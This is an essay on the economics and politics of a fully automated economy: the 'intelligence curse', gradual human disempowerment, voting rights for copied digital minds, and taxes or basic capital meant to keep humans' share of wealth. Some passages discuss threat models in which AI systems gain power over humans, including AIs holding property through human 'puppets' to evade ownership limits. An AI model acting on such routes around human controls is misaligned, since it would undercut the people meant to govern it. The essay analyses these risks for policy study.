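In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI that replaces labour to oil. A government funded by taxes on wages has a selfish reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises a pupil's future tax payments by $15,000 in today's money, so it more than pays for itself. If machines take all the jobs, the extra tax falls to zero but the schooling still costs $10,000. The state might still fund it because voters insist or because its rulers are kind, but it no longer profits from an educated population.

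Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the *intelligence curse*, after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have worse government or slower growth than others. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and they have a reason to develop other industries because their oil will run out.

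They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They would take a rise in the corporate share towards those oil figures as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so the source of a government's revenue cannot be the only thing that matters.

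Who owns the machines also matters. If humans own 99 per cent of all capital, earn the same return as digital minds and face the same tax rate, they pay 99 per cent of the tax on capital income, so the state still depends on human taxpayers, although mostly on rich ones. If their share falls to 10 per cent, they supply only a tenth of that revenue, and the state could manage without them. Political power could therefore follow wealth, provided owners have some leverage over the state, for example because they can move their capital abroad or stop investing.

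### What happened in states with oil

Political scientists have spent decades testing whether governments with an independent income share less power. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews the research and finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. From 1960 onwards, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico successfully became a democracy. The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers cut taxes and buy support, so fewer people demand a say. An experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers fits this explanation: a treatment based on taxation led them to monitor officials more closely, while one based on a windfall did not.

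Between 1960 and 1979, states with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic, but after 1979 states without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as states with it. Ross attributes the change to the oil nationalisations of the 1970s, which let governments collect profits that had gone to foreign companies.

If he is right, the danger from AI depends on who collects the income. A government that owned its country's data centres would resemble an oil state after nationalisation, which is a problem for anyone who wants public ownership of AI to protect ordinary people. If the data centres were privately owned, their owners might grow powerful enough to direct the government, and the history of oil is a less useful guide to that case.

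Some researchers doubt that oil has any such effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that lasting differences between countries could explain both their reliance on resources and their lack of democracy. When they allow for such differences, using data going back to 1800, they find no general tendency for resources to support autocracy. Andersen and Ross reply that oil could hardly have had this effect before governments controlled the profits. When they allow for a change around 1980, the result reverses. Their reply is convincing about the recent past, but it means that the evidence for oil's effect comes from only a few decades.

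The comparison gives much weaker support to the fear that existing democracies would collapse. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a smaller group finds that it stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions and undermines poorer ones. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada became major economic powers partly through resource booms and remained democratic throughout. *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik 2009) contrasts Norway and Botswana with Nigeria and Venezuela. Botswana held its first national election in 1965, two years before prospectors found its large diamond deposit at Orapa.

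Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts before it found oil. Its government has since saved the oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. That is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI arrives. But Norwegians still staff the ministries, serve in the army and pay most of the taxes. No country has been able to do without its people altogether, so Norway's experience doesn't show whether elections would survive full automation.

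Even autocracies with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt this fear would protect people after automation, because rulers with AI surveillance and cheap drones would have less reason to fear revolt and could take back what they had given.

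### How losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that gradual disempowerment, in which nobody seizes power, threatens humanity's survival. They say people have influence by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions cannot function without them. AI could weaken both sources of influence, and a loss in one part of society could cause losses elsewhere.

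Humans could lose political power without anyone wanting to disempower them. Suppose a country's AI companies come to earn most of its income. They can afford more lobbying, and their products write most of the news. Voters hear little criticism of AI, so they let the government replace its officials with AI. The government then depends less on its citizens and frees AI companies from rules that slow their growth.

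Culture could change in a similar way. The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* praises the paper's observation that human cultures have always had to keep people alive and productive. A belief that stopped everyone working would ruin the society that adopted it. If machines did the work, such a belief could spread without making the economy poorer.

How far these losses go depends on how strongly each one leads to the next. If losing one unit of influence causes a further loss of half a unit, and that causes a loss of a quarter, the total approaches

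1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2

If each loss of influence causes another nine-tenths as large, the total approaches ten times the first loss. If each causes another at least as large, the losses continue until no influence is left. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it would change as people reacted.

Jedlička (2026) bases an objection on those reactions in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People organise against changes they dislike, and they may act on what they expect to happen. Customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Expectations about AI could similarly cause major social conflict before the technology can replace everyone.

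Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but conflict need not end in people's favour. A government frightened by strikes might automate its police sooner. Resistance would also work best early, while officials and soldiers were still mostly human, but most people may not have lost enough by then to join in.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes a different criticism. It argues that the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) or end with a few people holding the power. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners stay in charge even if everyone else matters very little. Biological humans as a group would then keep political power only because a few of them held it, just as a few thrifty families could keep up the group's share of wealth, and most people would get equally little out of either.

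### Power from the ability to destroy

Trammell and Patel accept that a robot army could make revolutions easier to suppress, but they think democracy could survive when labour is no longer useful. They argue that a group can have power either because production needs it or because it can cause enough destruction, and that technology might spread destructive power even as it makes workers unnecessary. They imagine a disgruntled worker threatening to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This would be a crime today, but they use the example to argue that political systems, rather than technology, determine who can turn such power into influence.

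They hope for a system in which people have enough of this power to demand a say in government but too little to wreck the world. They compare the problem to physical fitness. People once got fit by working. When machines took over heavy work, obesity rose, and the remedy was to exercise on purpose. Similarly, people could deliberately maintain the political power they used to get as a by-product of their jobs.

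They do not think people can stay powerful by keeping their labour necessary. As long as labour is a bottleneck, growth keeps raising wages, which makes inventing a replacement increasingly profitable.

A member of the group behind the gradual disempowerment paper replied in a comment under the essay that biological weapons kill humans, so a state that runs on machines could survive them. If the threat worked, large numbers of people living freely would endanger the state, which would then want to restrict them. The commenter suggests that a smaller population of brains in vats would be easier to protect. People can also harm one another much more easily than they can harm a data centre in orbit. The commenter accepts that violence might still matter in the short term, but expects predictive policing and better-coordinated AIs to make revolts harder.

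The reply is strongest when digital minds or automated institutions control the state. Poor humans might still frighten human rulers by threatening to release a virus, since rich humans can catch it too, but that threat would give biological humans as a group little power over minds that have no bodies. Even against human rulers, a threat that could kill millions of bystanders is hard to use and easy to trigger by mistake, and it gives the rulers a strong reason to spy on everyone.

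Citizens could try to preserve less dangerous forms of leverage. A constitution might require human officers to approve the use of weapons, or give elected people the physical ability to cut power to government computers. A government that no longer needed its citizens would gain nothing from preserving their leverage, so they would probably have to set up such arrangements while it still depended on them.

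### Votes for copies

In 1994, Hanson wrote that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once uploads could copy themselves. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 1 billion digital minds, and the digital population doubles every year. For simplicity, everyone counts as a voter, including children.

| Years from the start | Digital minds | Human part of the vote if every copy has a vote | Part of the population without a vote if copies have none |
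|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 89% | 11% |
| 3 | 8 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 16 billion | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 32 billion | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 billion | 0.8% | 99.2% |

After three years the digital population passes the human one. If every copy can vote, humans then lose their majority, even if they still own 99 per cent of all wealth. Political power would move well before wealth, and the new majority could vote to take the wealth too. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the constitution would protect humans for only one more year, and a 90 per cent requirement for about three more.

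Copying could also decide elections long before digital minds were a majority. Suppose 160 million people vote and one side trails by 48 per cent to 52. It would need just over 6.4 million more votes to win. If running a mind costs $10,000 a year, running that many extra copies of a loyal supporter for one day would cost about $175 million, compared with the roughly $16 billion Americans spent on their federal elections in 2024. Requiring copies to live for a year before voting would raise the cost to $64 billion, but copies that earned enough to cover their running costs during that year would cost their backers nothing.

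If the voting age were 18, measured in calendar years since copying, humans in the example would keep their majority until year 21 instead of year 3, assuming the digital population could keep doubling for that long. If it were measured in years of experience, a new mind running at a thousand times human speed would qualify to vote in under a week.

If copies had no vote, humans would still decide elections, but after ten years the electorate would be less than 1 per cent of the population. White South Africans kept the majority from voting for decades when they were between about a seventh and a fifth of the population. Black workers' strikes helped to end that system, and digital minds would do a far larger share of the work than those workers did. Denying digital minds the vote would also give them less of a stake in the legal system that protects human property.

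Another possibility is to give each original mind one vote, which its copies would share. Hanson thought large families of copies could easily find candidates to represent them in a legislature. But if most uploads descended from about a thousand people, as he later expected, those uploads would have about a thousand votes against biological humans' 8 billion, which is barely different from having none. The rule would also be hard to apply to AIs built from scratch, since a company could claim that each slightly altered version was a new original.

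A two-chamber legislature might work better, with humans electing one chamber, digital minds electing the other, and both having to approve every law. The United States Senate already gives Wyoming as many seats as California, which has about 67 times as many people, and the Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote there without its consent. By year ten of the example, there would be 128 digital minds for every human. Digital minds also could not join the human electorate, whereas Californians can move to Wyoming.

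## Taxes, transfers and copying limits that could preserve the human share

A human chamber with a veto could block new taxes on human property. But the human share of wealth would still fall if digital minds saved more than humans, because that requires no change in the law. Suppose instead that humans still write the tax laws and can enforce them.

### The tax that holds the share steady

Let s be the human share of wealth, and suppose digital wealth grows faster than human wealth by d percentage points a year. The government taxes digital wealth at a yearly rate t and gives the money to humans, who save it. Digital wealth then grows t points more slowly. Human wealth grows faster by t times the ratio of digital to human wealth, which is t(1 − s)/s. The share holds steady when these two effects together close the gap:

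t + t(1 − s)/s = d, so t = s × d

With a gap of five points, the required tax looks like this:

| Human share | Yearly tax on digital wealth | Payment as part of human wealth | Payment as part of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.95% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 4.95% | 0.05% |

The rate falls as the human share shrinks, because a small tax on a large digital fortune adds a lot to a small human one. If the government instead fixes the rate permanently, the human share moves towards t/d. A fixed tax of 2.5 per cent moves it towards one half, whether humans start with 99 per cent of wealth or 10 per cent.

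These rates are low by present standards. If digital wealth earns 50 per cent a year, a 2.5 per cent tax on that wealth takes 5 per cent of the income, while the American federal government takes 21 per cent of corporate profits. The government could tax human and digital wealth at the same rate, as long as it paid the proceeds only to humans. If humans held half of all wealth, they would pay 2.5 per cent of their wealth in tax and receive payments equal to 5 per cent of it.

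The formula assumes that humans save every payment. If they spend all the money instead, the tax helps only by slowing the growth of digital wealth, and the required rate is the full 5 per cent whatever share of wealth humans hold. The formula also assumes that the government can find all digital wealth. If half of it is hidden, the rate on the rest must double. The formula leaves out any fall in saving and any movement of capital abroad, which may well matter more than the effects it includes.

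### Taxes that reach digital wealth and taxes that miss it

Some taxes that economists recommend for an automated economy would not slow the decline in the human share. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes relying on consumption taxes once wages shrink, while humans are still the main consumers. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction of spending now or later, so it gives nobody a reason to save less. If the government pays the revenue out equally, the tax protects poorer people's incomes and makes humans more equal, at the expense of people who spend a lot. But digital minds who reinvest everything never pay it, so the money only moves from some humans to others.

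Korinek and Lockwood anticipate this problem and compare taxation to harvesting at a later stage, when autonomous AI systems absorb more and more of what they produce. Humans can take more of the AI systems' capital now, or let it grow and take more later. In a simple model, the best yearly tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which humans discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent.

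A tax like this can be worth far more than its rate suggests. Suppose digital wealth is 100 and earns 50 per cent a year. After the tax it grows at 46 per cent, and the yearly payment to humans, which starts at 4, grows at the same pace. Discounted at 50 per cent, all the future payments are worth

4 / (0.50 − 0.46) = 100

The tax payments are worth as much as all digital wealth, because if digital minds never spend anything, humans eventually receive everything that is taken out. If the tax lasted only 20 years, the payments would be worth 55. Humans could live very well on these payments while their recorded share of wealth was close to zero, since a claim on future taxes is not property. The tax therefore protects human income much better than it protects the recorded share, and only for as long as humans can collect it.

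Hanson argued in 1994 that if voters forced politicians to act, taxing uploads and copies would be better than banning them, and the money should go to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads. He worried that governments would struggle to identify the losers. He also noted that if each copy counts as a person, the policy would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

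The effect of a tax per copy depends on whether copies earn more than their costs. The free mind in the earlier example earns 70 a year and has costs of 60, including the rent on its hardware. A tax of 5 halves what it can save and gives that 5 to humans. If competition has pushed its wage down to 60, it can pay the tax only if the wage rises to 65. Employers then want fewer minds, and some of the cost falls on the hardware's owners, who may well be humans. Hanson's tax therefore protects the human share best while digital minds are still well paid.

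A levy per copy also discourages copying, which a tax on profits need not do. Suppose an extra copy would add 8 to a company's yearly profit. If the government takes a quarter of all profit, the company still gains 6 and makes the copy. If the government instead charges 10 per copy, the company would lose 2, so it doesn't make the copy. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows the same thing in a model of firms deciding how many jobs to automate, where a proportional tax on profits changes none of their decisions. But the model covers only firms' choices within a given economy, so it doesn't show that investors would keep saving as much after the tax.

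Some American politicians and executives have recently proposed taxes on the use of AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several proposals from 2026, including two from business leaders. The investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal charge on each token, the unit in which AI companies bill for text, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a 3 per cent levy on revenue from model usage. The Michigan Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow wants a token tax to pay for a workforce fund. These plans aim to protect the incomes of people who lose their jobs.

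A fixed charge per token would be a poor way to do even that. Critics point out that companies decide how to divide text into tokens, and that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a charge set at a tenth of the price would be 20 times the price a year later. Growiec and colleagues point out that, in the longer run, a tax on AI services would raise almost nothing once software's share of income approached zero.

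Land is better to tax in one respect, because its owners can't move it abroad. If humans hold half of all wealth, the offsetting payment comes to 2.5 per cent of all income from wealth. Natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income, so if digital minds owned half of them, a tax that took all the rent on that half would raise just enough to fund the payment. Trammell and Patel point out that a tax cannot exceed the rent, because then nobody would want to own the land. A land tax could therefore preserve the human share only if the gap in growth rates stayed small, or if land became much scarcer.

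### A simulation with an outside owner

Wossnig's model gives some idea of how much difference the choice of tax makes. It follows 2,000 simulated residents of a country whose AI belongs to a foreign company. The company charges a licence fee worth about 13 per cent of the country's output and uses the money to buy the country's capital. By the end, it owns the following shares:

| Policy | Foreign owner's share of the country's capital |
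|---|---|
| No tax on the AI income | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid to residents | 40% |

The robot tax does little because competition keeps profits on robots low, and most of the lasting profit comes from owning the AI model. The tax on the licence fee works best because it takes money the owner would otherwise reinvest and gives it to residents. A tax on residents' wealth takes nothing from the foreign owner, though it makes wealth far more equal among residents.

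An AI that owned itself could take the place of the foreign company in the model, which in one way fits a free AI better. Wossnig warns that his figures are extreme because the foreign owner can buy only the country's capital, and an AI that reinvested everything would behave in much the same way. But an AI inside the country would not need to send a fee across the border, so the most effective tax in the table might raise no revenue.

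Wossnig assumes that the fee is a constant share of output and considers this cautious. If that share rises as automation spreads, the untaxed owner ends up with almost all the capital.

### Cash or capital

How humans receive the money matters nearly as much as how the government raises it. A fixed cash income can prevent hunger, but in an economy growing at 50 per cent a year it shrinks about 150-fold relative to average income in a decade. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying a basic income to total capital or its earnings, though they expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases. Tying the income to capital keeps human incomes growing with the economy and makes them more equal, but it protects the human share of wealth only if people save part of what they receive.

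*Universal basic capital* gives every person a claim on capital and its income. The claim grows with the capital, so nobody has to vote for an increase. Growiec and colleagues consider it the only policy in their survey that directly spreads ownership as well as income. One proposal they discuss would make large firms give some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal claims to everyone.

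Moving company shares from rich humans to poor ones does not immediately change the human share of wealth. If the shares go into a common fund, the later human share depends on how much of its return the fund pays out. Suppose humans own 99 per cent of all wealth and put a tenth of what they own into a fund that reinvests everything. Even if they keep spending a tenth of the income from the rest, the human share settles at about 91 per cent. The result would be the same if a few thrifty families held that tenth and reinvested all its income, but the fund belongs to everyone.

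People would need money before the fund could pay them much. Household wealth worldwide is very roughly $500 trillion, so a tenth of it is about $6,000 per person. If the fund paid out half of 1 per cent of its value each year, everyone would get $30 in the first year. With a return of 50 per cent, the payment would reach about $4,300 after ten years and $51,000 after fifteen. The payout would slow the fund's growth so little that digital minds who began with 1 per cent of all wealth would need more than 450 years to catch up with it. But people who lost their wages in the second year would need a cash income until the payments grew.

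Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, or the effect on inequality would collapse. Barring sales would also help preserve the human share. A person short of cash would sell to the highest bidder, and the most patient savers, who value future income most, would tend to outbid everyone else. If those savers were digital, universal basic capital would become a one-off cash payment, and humans would no longer own the capital.

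Congress faced a similar choice after allotment had cost Native Americans so much land. In 1971 it gave Alaska Natives about 44 million acres through new corporations, and banned shareholders from selling their shares for 20 years. In 1987, before the ban expired, Congress extended it unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it.

Under a 2025 law, the United States government deposits $1,000 in an investment account, called a Trump account, for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American companies and generally stays there until the child turns 18. With about 3.6 million births a year, annual deposits come to less than 0.003 per cent of American household wealth. At a return of 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously, $1,000 would become about $8 million in 18 years, but other reinvested fortunes would have grown just as fast. The owner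 could also then withdraw and spend the money, so the accounts lack the limit on spending that would matter most for the human share.

### Rules about spending

A government could also close the gap in growth rates without transfers, by requiring digital minds to spend at least the share of their wealth that humans spend each year, say 5 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest a spending minimum for people, but note that it amounts to a 100 per cent tax on saving above some level. They also expect people to get round it by "spending" on things close to investment, such as research. Digital minds could get round it even more easily by spending money on copies of themselves, which would be new workers. Where the rule did work, it would waste resources that a tax would have given to humans.

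Limiting human spending would be cheaper than taxing digital minds or stopping them from copying themselves. Trammell and Patel consider a maximum spending rate for poorer people, who might otherwise use up the capital that they and their heirs depend on. A limit on all humans could also protect the human share if it made their spending grow more slowly than their wealth. It would restrict people who wanted to spend their money sooner, and they could vote against it.

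### Limits on copying and owning

A cap on copies could easily reduce the share of wealth held by people who cannot copy themselves, even though it seems to protect them. Suppose a cap makes digital workers so scarce that the wage in the example rises from 70 to 100. Each permitted mind then has a surplus of 40 a year instead of 10. If the minds are free and paid nothing for their permits, they can save four times as much.

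Selling the permits solves this, because bidders will pay nearly 40 a year for each one. Growiec and colleagues describe such a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones, cap the production of robots and computing power, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Growiec and colleagues compare this to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income, but consider it harder to evade because owners must buy the permit before they build. The plan protects human income, and also the human share if people save the payments. The cap also slows growth, which gives everyone more time to adapt but makes humans poorer than they could have been.

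Outright bans would be harder to maintain. Hanson expected that without a world government or strong agreements, some country would develop uploads anyway, and that even a world government might miss secret copying. He also thought delaying uploads would make the transition more sudden and less equal, since cheaper computers would let the first uploads make more copies before anyone could compete with them.

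Governments could instead limit what AIs may own. American law already requires US citizens to hold at least three-quarters of the voting shares in a domestic airline. A similar rule for every company could keep most recorded wealth in human hands. But Growiec and colleagues mention that an AI might operate through human "puppets". The register would still list a human owner if a person held shares on an AI's instructions and handed over the dividends, so ownership limits protect humans' recorded share of wealth more reliably than their income or control.

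### What happens when capital can leave

All the taxes on movable capital face the same obstacle, which is that investors can put new investment in a lower-tax country without moving the factories they already own. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she puts all her new investment in the second country, they estimate that it will hold twice as much of her capital as the first after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or within a year at 100 per cent.

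With continuous compounding, the process takes about eight years at 5 per cent, ten months at 50 per cent, and 18 days if wealth doubles every month. It is faster still if machines wear out or become obsolete quickly, because their replacements go abroad too.

Today, investors who leave a rich country lose access to its skilled workers, who are hard to find elsewhere. Owners of robot factories would not need those workers, so they could leave more easily. Digital taxpayers could leave too, since Hanson expected uploads to travel over ordinary communication lines. Simulations based on present behaviour may therefore underestimate how much wealth a tax would drive away. In Wossnig's model, a 5 per cent wealth tax moves only 7.6 per cent of household wealth offshore, but that figure is based on studies of rich people who have homes, families and slow-growing fortunes.

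Governments can sometimes force a tax haven to cooperate. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The threat worked because the Swiss economy was far smaller than the American one and needed access to it. In the two-country example with a 50 per cent return, the low-tax country has about 23 times as much of the investor's capital after five years. Trammell and Patel fear that a haven could outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to punish it.

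Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base firms' payments into a public fund on their sales within the country, wherever their factories are. A firm that wants human customers there would then have to pay. This is only a partial solution, because humans would need it most if digital minds mostly sold to one another, and it would be less effective in that case.

Capital flight doesn't necessarily lower the human share by itself. A Frenchwoman who owns shares in a tax haven's factories keeps her wealth when production moves there. But France loses the tax revenue it needed to offset the faster growth of digital wealth. Every large country would have to agree on a tax, even though each would gain by staying out of the agreement.

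### Whether the taxes would do more harm than good

Even a worldwide tax might hurt the people it was meant to help. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that Trammell and Patel's capital tax would fall on workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 per cent after tax. If the government takes a fifth of that income, capital must earn 6.25 per cent before tax. Capital earns that much only when it is scarcer, which leaves each worker with fewer machines and a lower wage. Albrecht says owners could still save less even if an international agreement stopped them from moving their capital.

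This objection is serious while most people still live on wages, but it is much weaker in the economy that threatens the human share, because once wages are negligible, owners can pass little of the tax on to workers. Albrecht's savers also stop investing only when their return falls below some minimum, and he puts the reward they need for waiting at 3 to 5 per cent. A tax that cuts the return from 50 per cent to 47.5 per cent would leave it far above that minimum, even if faster obsolescence used up part of it.

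A tax on capital would still slow growth. Trammell and Patel accept that it would do more damage after full automation than it does today, because growth would then depend directly on saving. If humans hold half of all wealth, the offsetting tax makes human and digital wealth both grow at 47.5 per cent. Without the tax, total growth would rise towards 50 per cent as the digital minds, which save more, came to hold a larger share of wealth. Humans would receive little of that extra growth.

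Hanson worried more about keeping the peace with uploads, and warned that "especially heavy" taxes on them might be especially unwise. A tax of a twentieth of their income does not sound heavy, but to preserve the human share it would have to continue for as long as digital minds save more than humans do. The tax Hanson himself proposed could end, because it was meant to compensate people who lose out from the transition.

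The tax would affect patient minds most. A mind that spends its income loses a twentieth of that income each year and little else. One that reinvests everything has half as much after 28 years as it would have had without the tax, and a tenth as much after 92. The most determined savers, whose growth the tax is meant to offset, would therefore have the strongest reason to get rid of it.

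## Whether a smaller share would be a loss

The case for such a tax depends on what people would lose if they were rich but held only a small share of all wealth, assuming nobody takes what they own.

### Goods that others cannot outbid you for

A cure for cancer works just as well if somebody else is a thousand times richer than the patient. The same is true of a warm house, good food and a long life, as long as their prices don't rise faster than human wealth. Ben Thompson of Stratechery asks whether it matters who owns the robots if every material desire is met, and for goods like these it doesn't.

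A group whose share of wealth shrinks can lose access to scarce places, even if it grows richer. Suppose 1,000 lakeside plots are for sale and every bidder offers the same fraction of their wealth. A group with 99 per cent of the wealth gets about 990 plots. If its share falls to 10 per cent, it gets about 100, however rich its members are. But digital minds compete for the plots only if they want them. Hanson's uploads crowd into a few cities and care little for the countryside, so humans with 1 per cent of all wealth might still get nearly every beach. They would have much more trouble bidding for energy or computing power.

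Status also depends on comparison, but not necessarily with digital minds. Thompson thinks happiness depends mostly on how people compare themselves with others. He recalls that his first flight, at about ten, gave him some standing in small-town Wisconsin because many of his friends had never flown. Social media now lets everyone compare themselves with strangers on private jets. Humans who watched digital minds prosper might feel poor in the same way. But few people feel poorer when a pension fund grows. If all human fortunes grew at the same rate, each person would keep the same rank among humans even as the human share of wealth collapsed. Thompson suggests that spreading across the galaxy would help, because people would no longer see how the others live.

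In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a permanent underclass. Dario Amodei has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander jokes that their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. That outcome depends on Amodei keeping his pledge, which people who start with nothing can't safely rely on. But Alexander has a fair point that people who already own a little of everything could lose this contest and still be rich.

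### Whether each further galaxy is worth as much as the last

Suppose a woman would have $99 billion if humans kept 99 per cent of all wealth, and $1 billion if their share fell to 1 per cent of the same total. How much she loses depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to her:

| How she values wealth | What she loses with the smaller share |
|---|---|
| Her wants are mostly met after a few million dollars | About 0.1% of the value |
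| Each doubling of her wealth is worth the same | 6.6 of the 20.6 doublings she would have had |
| Each dollar is worth the same | 99% of the value |

In the first row, wealth of W dollars has a value of W / (W + 1,000,000), so her first million takes her halfway to complete satisfaction. In the second row, the value is the number of doublings it takes to reach W from about $62,500, roughly the average person's wealth today.

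Hardly anyone wants $99 billion for personal comfort, so most people are probably close to the first row in what they want for themselves. They may be closer to the last row in what they want for the world. For example, someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could always use another galaxy's resources to support more of them.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* works out what this second attitude implies. A civilisation starting from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value rises in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. By the same reasoning, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system, because that chance is worth 200,000 galaxies on average.

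Most people would find that choice fanatical, which is a reason to think that value levels off as resources grow. But Forethought points out that this may change little in practice. If value levels off with the total amount of good in a vast universe full of other civilisations, humanity can change that total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Doubling the number of galaxies humans use would still roughly double the value they add. To avoid this conclusion, a person has to put a low ceiling on the value of humanity's own contribution, whatever exists elsewhere. Forethought finds such views implausible, though they seem close to how most people think about a good future.

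Even someone who values every galaxy equally need not want humans to own them. Forethought argues that the best uses of resources may be far better than almost any others, so a universe of free and happy beings could still fall far short of what is possible. Humans could use resources badly as easily as digital minds could, so on this view the human share matters only to the extent that humans would use them better.

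### The comparison per head

Suppose 8 billion humans own 10 per cent of all wealth and 8 trillion digital minds own the other 90 per cent. Each human is then richer than each digital mind by a factor of

(10 / 8 billion) / (90 / 8 trillion) ≈ 111

Humans could hold only a tenth of all wealth and still be the upper class. If total wealth has grown a thousandfold from roughly $500 trillion, the average human has $6.25 million and the average digital mind has about $56,000, a little less than the average human has today.

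Anyone who wants all these minds to be equally rich should therefore want the human share to fall much further, to about 0.1 per cent. Each human would then have about $62,000, so a thousandfold growth in wealth would have left people roughly where they started. Other ideas of fairness give very different answers:

| What a fair division would equalise | Human share |
|---|---|
| Wealth per mind | 0.1% |
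| Wealth per mind, with each digital mind counted at a tenth because it has a 10% chance of being conscious | 1% |
| Standard of living, if a human costs 120 times as much to keep | 11% |
| Wealth per original person, if all the digital minds are copies of 1,000 people | Over 99.999% |
| Wealth per conscious being, if digital minds are not conscious | 100% |

The figure of 120 comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, in which Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. On that assumption, humans with about a tenth of all wealth would be 111 times as rich per person as everyone else but would live only about as well.

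Shulman and Bostrom draw nearly the opposite lesson from how little digital minds need to live. A unit of energy supports 120 times as much digital life as human life, which is a strong reason to give it to digital minds when resources are scarce. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a *super-beneficiary*, and list nine ways digital minds could qualify, including faster thought, more intense pleasure and desires that are very easy to satisfy. A simple utilitarian would give everything to such beings and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Needing few resources therefore weakens a digital mind's claim if the aim is to make everyone equally well off, but strengthens it if the aim is to produce as much well-being as possible.

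*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, yet first cite how fast digital minds could multiply. The difference between individuals and groups matters for fairness. Suppose a human would lose her home so that a million digital minds could each gain one pleasant minute. Their combined gains might outweigh her loss, even though no single mind has a claim close to hers. Someone who compares claims one at a time can therefore let humans keep much more, unless each digital mind also stands to lose something serious. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners might routinely delete obsolete minds that could have lived for centuries, and a mind facing deletion has as urgent a claim as a hungry human.

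Counting all copies of one person as a single person produces absurd results. In the example, each original would be entitled to $62.5 million, which is less than a cent for each of her 8 billion copies. After a few years, each copy also has her own memories and friends, and being deleted still matters to her even if another copy survives. If copies were one person, the digital minds in the example would be a thousand people with $450 trillion each. That is 72 million times as much as the average human would have, and the case for taxing them would be overwhelming.

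Copying can still justify some special rules. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would surely ration births or make parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If such rules would be fair for humans, similar ones would be fair for digital minds. These rules limit the creation of new minds at other people's expense, but don't justify giving less to a mind that already exists.

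A different view is that a fair share is whatever people end up with through honest work, saving and trade. Any of the percentages in the table could then be fair. The difficulty is the starting point, since humans would begin with nearly everything mainly because they were there first.

### Hanson's descendants

Hanson's comparison of copying with parenthood implies that uploads might reasonably choose to be poor. An upload who makes many copies shows that she prefers "many poorer copies to a single richer copy". Because the copies start with her values, they are much more likely than children to approve of her decision.

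But a copy can change her mind when she already owes the debt. Selection also favours minds that value life even when it is hard, so the copies' contentment partly reflects which minds were copied. This doesn't make their contentment false, but it does mean that most people alive today would not have made the same choice and cannot judge the copies' lives by asking whether they would enjoy them.

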